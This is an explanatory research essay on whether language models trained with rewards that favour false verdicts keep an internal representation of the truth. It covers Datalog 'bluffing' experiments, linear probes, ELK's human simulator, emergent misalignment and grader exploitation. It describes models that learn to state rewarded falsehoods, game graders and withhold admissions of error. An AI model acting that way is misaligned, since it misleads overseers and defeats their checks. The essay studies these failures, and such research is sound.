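When a grader's verdicts match the truth, a model that tracks the verdicts behaves the same way as one that tracks the truth. Researchers can separate the two by rewarding a false claim more than a true one. They can then check which claim the model makes and whether its activations still distinguish true from false.

### Reporting what happened or predicting the judge

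ARC, a research organisation founded by Paul Christiano, described the two possibilities in the 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and another part, the *reporter*, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the answer.

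Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. A *direct translator* answers according to what the system has inferred about the diamond. A *human simulator* gives the answer that a person watching the video would give. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes two cases that distinguish them. In one, the diamond is safe. In the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show the same picture as before. The human simulator must give the same answer in both cases, because the person would see the same video. The direct translator can give different answers if the system has detected the theft.

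A proper scoring rule doesn't favour the direct translator. Both reporters can have a Brier loss of 0 on the simple cases. If the hacked camera fools the person labelling a case, that person records the outcome as "safe". The direct translator then has a Brier loss of 1 because it gave "the diamond is safe" a probability of 0, while the human simulator has a loss of 0.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a page by the research group EleutherAI, describes asking the model what it thinks as the most common approach to this problem. But a human simulator would also answer that question as the judge would.

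Telling the two apart requires a task where researchers know the truth and can choose to reward something else.

### Paying for a claim that nobody checks

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, built such a task from propositional Datalog, a simple logical language. Each question lists some facts, some rules and a goal, and asks whether the goal follows. For example, if the facts are p1 and p2, one rule derives p3 from p1 and p2, and another derives p4 from p3, then the goal p4 follows. If the second rule requires p6 instead of p3, and p6 can't be derived, then p4 doesn't follow. The actual questions use 20 symbols. The researchers made each question whose goal doesn't follow by changing one symbol in a question whose goal does, so the two versions have the same length and number of rules.

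The model answers "derivable" and gives a proof, or answers "underivable" and lists everything that does follow. A program can check the proof or the list. The reward is 1 for "derivable" with a valid proof, 0.6 for "derivable" without one, r for "underivable" with a correct list, and 0 for "underivable" with an incorrect list. Answering "derivable" to an underivable question therefore always earns 0.6, even though the answer is false.

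Bottman and Oblomkov call this false answer a *bluff*. They deliberately reward it to imitate software testing, where the verdict "this program is correct" receives a test-based reward whenever the tests miss a bug.

An honest answer to an underivable question earns r only if the list is correct, so it earns pr on average, where p is the probability of a correct list. A bluff always earns b, here 0.6. The main model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, wrote a correct list in 77% of its attempts before this training. At that rate, an honest answer earns about 0.48 on average when r is 0.621, or 80% of what a bluff earns. When r is 0.831, it earns about 0.64, or 107%.

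Training again uses GRPO, which reinforces responses that earn more than the average of their group, here of eight. If four responses are bluffs and four are honest, and r is 0.621, each bluff is about 0.06 above the average and each honest answer is about 0.06 below it on average. Bluffs therefore become more common. This reasoning predicts that honest answers will survive if

pr/b > 1.

Derivable questions complicate the prediction. "Derivable" is the right answer to them, so learning to give it there also makes the model likelier to give it where it is false. Bottman and Oblomkov's fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is

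p̃r/b > 1 + κ,

where κ measures the pull from the derivable questions, and p̃ is the success rate weighted towards the questions on which the model still gives both verdicts. At the start, 1 + κ is about 3.7. It falls towards 1 within the first 18 steps, as the model settles on "derivable" for nearly all the derivable questions. Afterwards the simpler condition applies, with the model's current success rate in place of p.

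This reward isn't a scoring rule, because the model states no probability. The reward depends on the model's verdict and on the proof or list that supports it. The experiment shows what happens to the model's answers and activations when a false claim is rewarded, but it can't show how a model's stated confidence responds to false verdicts.

### When honest answers disappear

Before training on this reward, the model answered "underivable" to 99% of the underivable test questions. The table gives that percentage after training, which took 160 steps in the runs at 0.95 and 100 in the others.

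| pr/b, using the starting success rate | Runs | Underivable questions answered honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 3 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 4 | 68–85% |
| 1.07 | 2 | 94–96% |
| 3.00 | 1 | 100% |

In the runs at 0.80 and below, the model ended up calling almost every goal derivable, whether or not it was, so its verdicts couldn't be used to tell which goals were.

The runs at 0.95 did not follow the simple rule because the model got better at writing correct lists. The share of honest answers first fell to between 6% and 48%, but the success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, which made honest answers earn more reward than bluffs. To check this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a *lottery* that rewarded "underivable" at random, regardless of whether the list was correct, with the same average reward at the start. All four lottery runs at 0.95 ended with at most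 1% honest answers.

They also trained two models to judge Python programs and one to answer school mathematics problems or say "I don't know". Across all the tasks, no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. But rewarding one verdict too heavily caused the opposite error. When the average reward for finding a bug was three times that for calling a program correct, the two programming models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74%.

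### A probe from before the reward

The word "bluff" implies that the model can still tell which goals follow. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe before applying the reward. It used activations at the last token of the question, before the model answered, to predict whether the goal was derivable. They fitted it on 70% of 800 questions and tested it on the rest. In layer 27, which they chose for the probe's accuracy on the starting model, the probe was right 99% of the time.

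The researchers then applied the probe to the trained models without changing its weights or cutoff. For comparison, they fitted a new probe to each trained model.

| pr/b | Honest answers | AUROC of old probe | Accuracy of old probe | Accuracy of new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 0.92 | 51% | 97.5% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 0.94 | 52% | 97.5% |
| 0.80, two runs | 0% | 0.97–0.98 | 54–64% | 97.5% |
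| 0.95, four runs | 68–85% | 0.99–1.00 | 91–95% | 97.5–98.3% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 99% | 99.6% |

In all ten collapsed versions of this model, the old probe still gave derivable goals higher scores than underivable ones almost every time (AUROC 0.92 to 0.99), although the models' verdicts no longer distinguished the two. Six of the ten had trained on the lottery.

But the old probe's accuracy was often close to 50%. It classifies a question as derivable if the score is above 0. Underivable questions had average scores between −18 and −9 in the runs that ended honest, but between 2 and 13 in the collapsed runs, where derivable questions averaged between 22 and 27. Training had moved most of the underivable questions above 0 without mixing the two groups, so someone who trusted the old cutoff would have made much the same mistakes as the model. A higher cutoff would separate the groups again,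 but choosing one requires some questions with known answers.

The old probe performed worst where bluffing was rewarded most. Its AUROC was 0.92 in the single run at 0.40, compared with 0.97 and 0.98 in the runs at 0.80. A new probe was equally accurate in all three runs, so the information was still there, but the old direction had become a slightly worse way to read it.

On harder questions, with three-step proofs, the probe was only 90% accurate before training. Its AUROC in the six collapsed models from that starting point was between 0.90 and 0.95. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test the probe on the programming or mathematics tasks, and they used only linear probes at one position in the text.

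### What the old probe may be detecting

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that a collapsed model no longer reports the truth but still represents it. Their measurements support this insofar as the activations carry information about which goals follow. It is less clear that the model has a belief separate from its answer.

The starting model almost always answered correctly, so "the goal follows" and "the model is about to answer 'derivable'" were nearly the same label. The probe might therefore measure the model's tendency to answer "derivable". If training increased that tendency on every question, the scores of underivable questions would rise above 0 but stay below those of derivable questions, as they did. Bottman and Oblomkov's other measurements make this plausible. Before training, an update on one question moved the verdict on other questions by a similar amount, as if it changed a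 bias they all shared.

On this reading, the collapsed model resembles a doctor who has started to prescribe antibiotics to everyone because she no longer requires much evidence. She may still find some cases more convincing than others, and her judgement still contains information about who is ill, but she needn't privately think that any particular prescription is wrong. Comparing the probe's scores with the probabilities that the collapsed model gives to the two verdicts would help to distinguish this lower standard of evidence from a hidden belief.

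A model may not use the information a probe can read, so another test would be to change the activations along the probe's direction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction to steer a model towards correct answers, including using the direction of a correctness probe. Steering changed the model's outputs, but none of the directions consistently changed its success on new questions.

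The reward also gave the model some incentive to keep the distinction. "Derivable" earned 1 with a valid proof and 0.6 without one, so even a model that always answered "derivable" could score higher by finding a proof when one existed. Giving every answer of "derivable" the same reward would be a harder test of whether the representation persists.

### Old directions and new probes

Fitting a new probe to a model after further training tests something different from reusing the old probe. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared a model with 0.6 billion parameters with a public version of it further trained by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. In each model, a newly fitted probe perfectly separated 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions. But the two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.44 across layers, and 0.17 in the layer where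 they differed most.

Nabi's probes distinguish kinds of question rather than true and false claims. A classifier that used only the words in the questions was right 96% of the time, so the task was also easy. The experiment is still a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning leaves a probe's direction unchanged.

Low similarity doesn't show that the old direction has stopped working, because many directions can separate two groups that are far apart. In the middle layers of Nabi's starting model, two methods found directions with a similarity as low as about 0.73, yet both directions separated the questions almost perfectly. Researchers have to test the old probe on the new model to learn whether it still works, as Bottman and Oblomkov did.

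Bottman and Oblomkov also describe results from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026), which studied models after reinforcement learning on tasks where they could earn reward by exploiting the grader. Probes fitted to the trained models for that task could still separate honest code from code that exploited the grader, but newly fitted probes for deception in general did much worse. The information that survived therefore seems to have been fairly specific to the task. Code that exploits a grader may also differ from honest code in ways that have little to do with whether the model represents anything as false.

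They also cite a study by Shi and colleagues (2026) that is closer to their own test. Fine-tuning on example answers damaged a model's ability to say "I don't know", but probes fitted to the original model still separated answerable from unanswerable questions. Here too, training changed what the model said more than it changed what probes could read from its activations.

### Wrong answers and unreliable judges

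Models readily learn to give wrong answers that a grader rewards, as Rad and colleagues' programming model did. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained reasoning models on narrow subjects with graders that rewarded incorrect responses. All but one, a model trained on health questions, eventually reached about the maximum reward.

The models in *Persona Features* also began to misbehave outside the subjects they had trained on, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The paper suggests that the reward may have drawn on a representation the models already had. If the models had learned only a list of wrong answers, the misbehavior would probably not have spread. A general category of false answers could explain the spread, but so could a general tendency to act like someone who gives bad advice.

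Some graders are wrong only in certain contexts. Mallen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question, and to answer correctly otherwise. Probes could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. However, keeping track of both answers was useful in this training, and it would not be for a model trained only on a wrong key.

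A model that has learned a false answer may or may not admit the mistake later. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes models' disclosure of their own failures as unstable under reinforcement learning. An admission would show that the model can still produce the right answer, but a model that refuses to admit the mistake may also be able to produce it.

A less extreme example of a bad grader is a judge that is sometimes wrong. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained the same model for 100 steps on several rewards and compared all the results with reference answers. On 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.9% with an answer key and to 76.8% with a judge model designed to account for its own uncertainty. It reached 75.5% with a simpler judge and 72.8% with random rewards. The answer key's lead over the better judge was well within the margin of error,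 so that judge's mistakes did little harm here. But because the two results were so close, the experiment can't show whether the model learned to find the truth or to satisfy the judge.

Training a model on feedback from judges who can't fully check its answers may teach it to mislead people. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues as showing this, though a later paper questions whether the 2025 paper's evidence is valid.

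In theory, a model's stated confidence should follow the answer key even when the key is wrong, as in the 1904 Olympics example. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) even defines calibration by whether the model's answer matches the reference answer.

A calibration reward could make bluffing more attractive. Suppose a designer used Damani and colleagues' reward on the Datalog questions, with a grader that accepted every "derivable" answer and every "underivable" answer with a correct list. A bluff with a confidence of 1 would earn 1. An honest answer with a 77% chance of acceptance would earn at most 0.77² ≈ 0.59 on average, compared with 0.77 under a correctness-only reward. The Brier term would lower the reward for the uncertain honest answer but not for the false answer stated with certainty. Bottman and Oblomkov's models stated no confidence, so their runs don't test this prediction.

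### Where the distinction came from

Bottman and Oblomkov's probe was already 99% accurate before they applied the reward. Their experiment therefore shows that a representation of truth can persist under a reward that favours false answers, but it doesn't show that a reward created the representation.

It also does not show that the distinction came from pretraining alone. Before the reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fine-tuned the model on 11,700 Datalog questions with correct verdicts and checked proofs or lists. That training may have created the distinction or made it much easier for a linear probe to find. If so, the model would have learned the distinction from a record of what was true, though not from a scoring rule.

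*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) studied a model trained with a reward to state calibrated confidence. It suggests that the pretrained model already contains the relevant signal and that training improves how the model translates that signal into stated confidence, which fits Sarfati and colleagues' results.

Earlier training on false examples can also limit what a later reward achieves. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), researchers first trained a model on varied reasoning that ended in wrong answers, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. That model did worse on all six tests than one that had skipped the first stage.

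To test whether a reward can create a representation of truth, researchers would need to start with a model whose activations don't yet separate true claims from false ones. They could train one copy on correct verdicts from a grader and another on verdicts that follow a different rule, then fit probes for truth and for the verdict to each copy. If the second copy learned to represent only the verdict, the grader's accuracy would have determined which distinction the model learned.

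Bottman and Oblomkov's runs lasted at most 200 steps, and their largest model had 3.8 billion parameters. Longer training might erase a distinction that no longer affects the reward, and larger models might keep more of it. Every Datalog question also has an exact answer that the model can work out from the prompt. With a disputed historical fact or a wrong entry in a reference file, the model would have to rely on what it had learned from other people's text, which may contain the same mistake.
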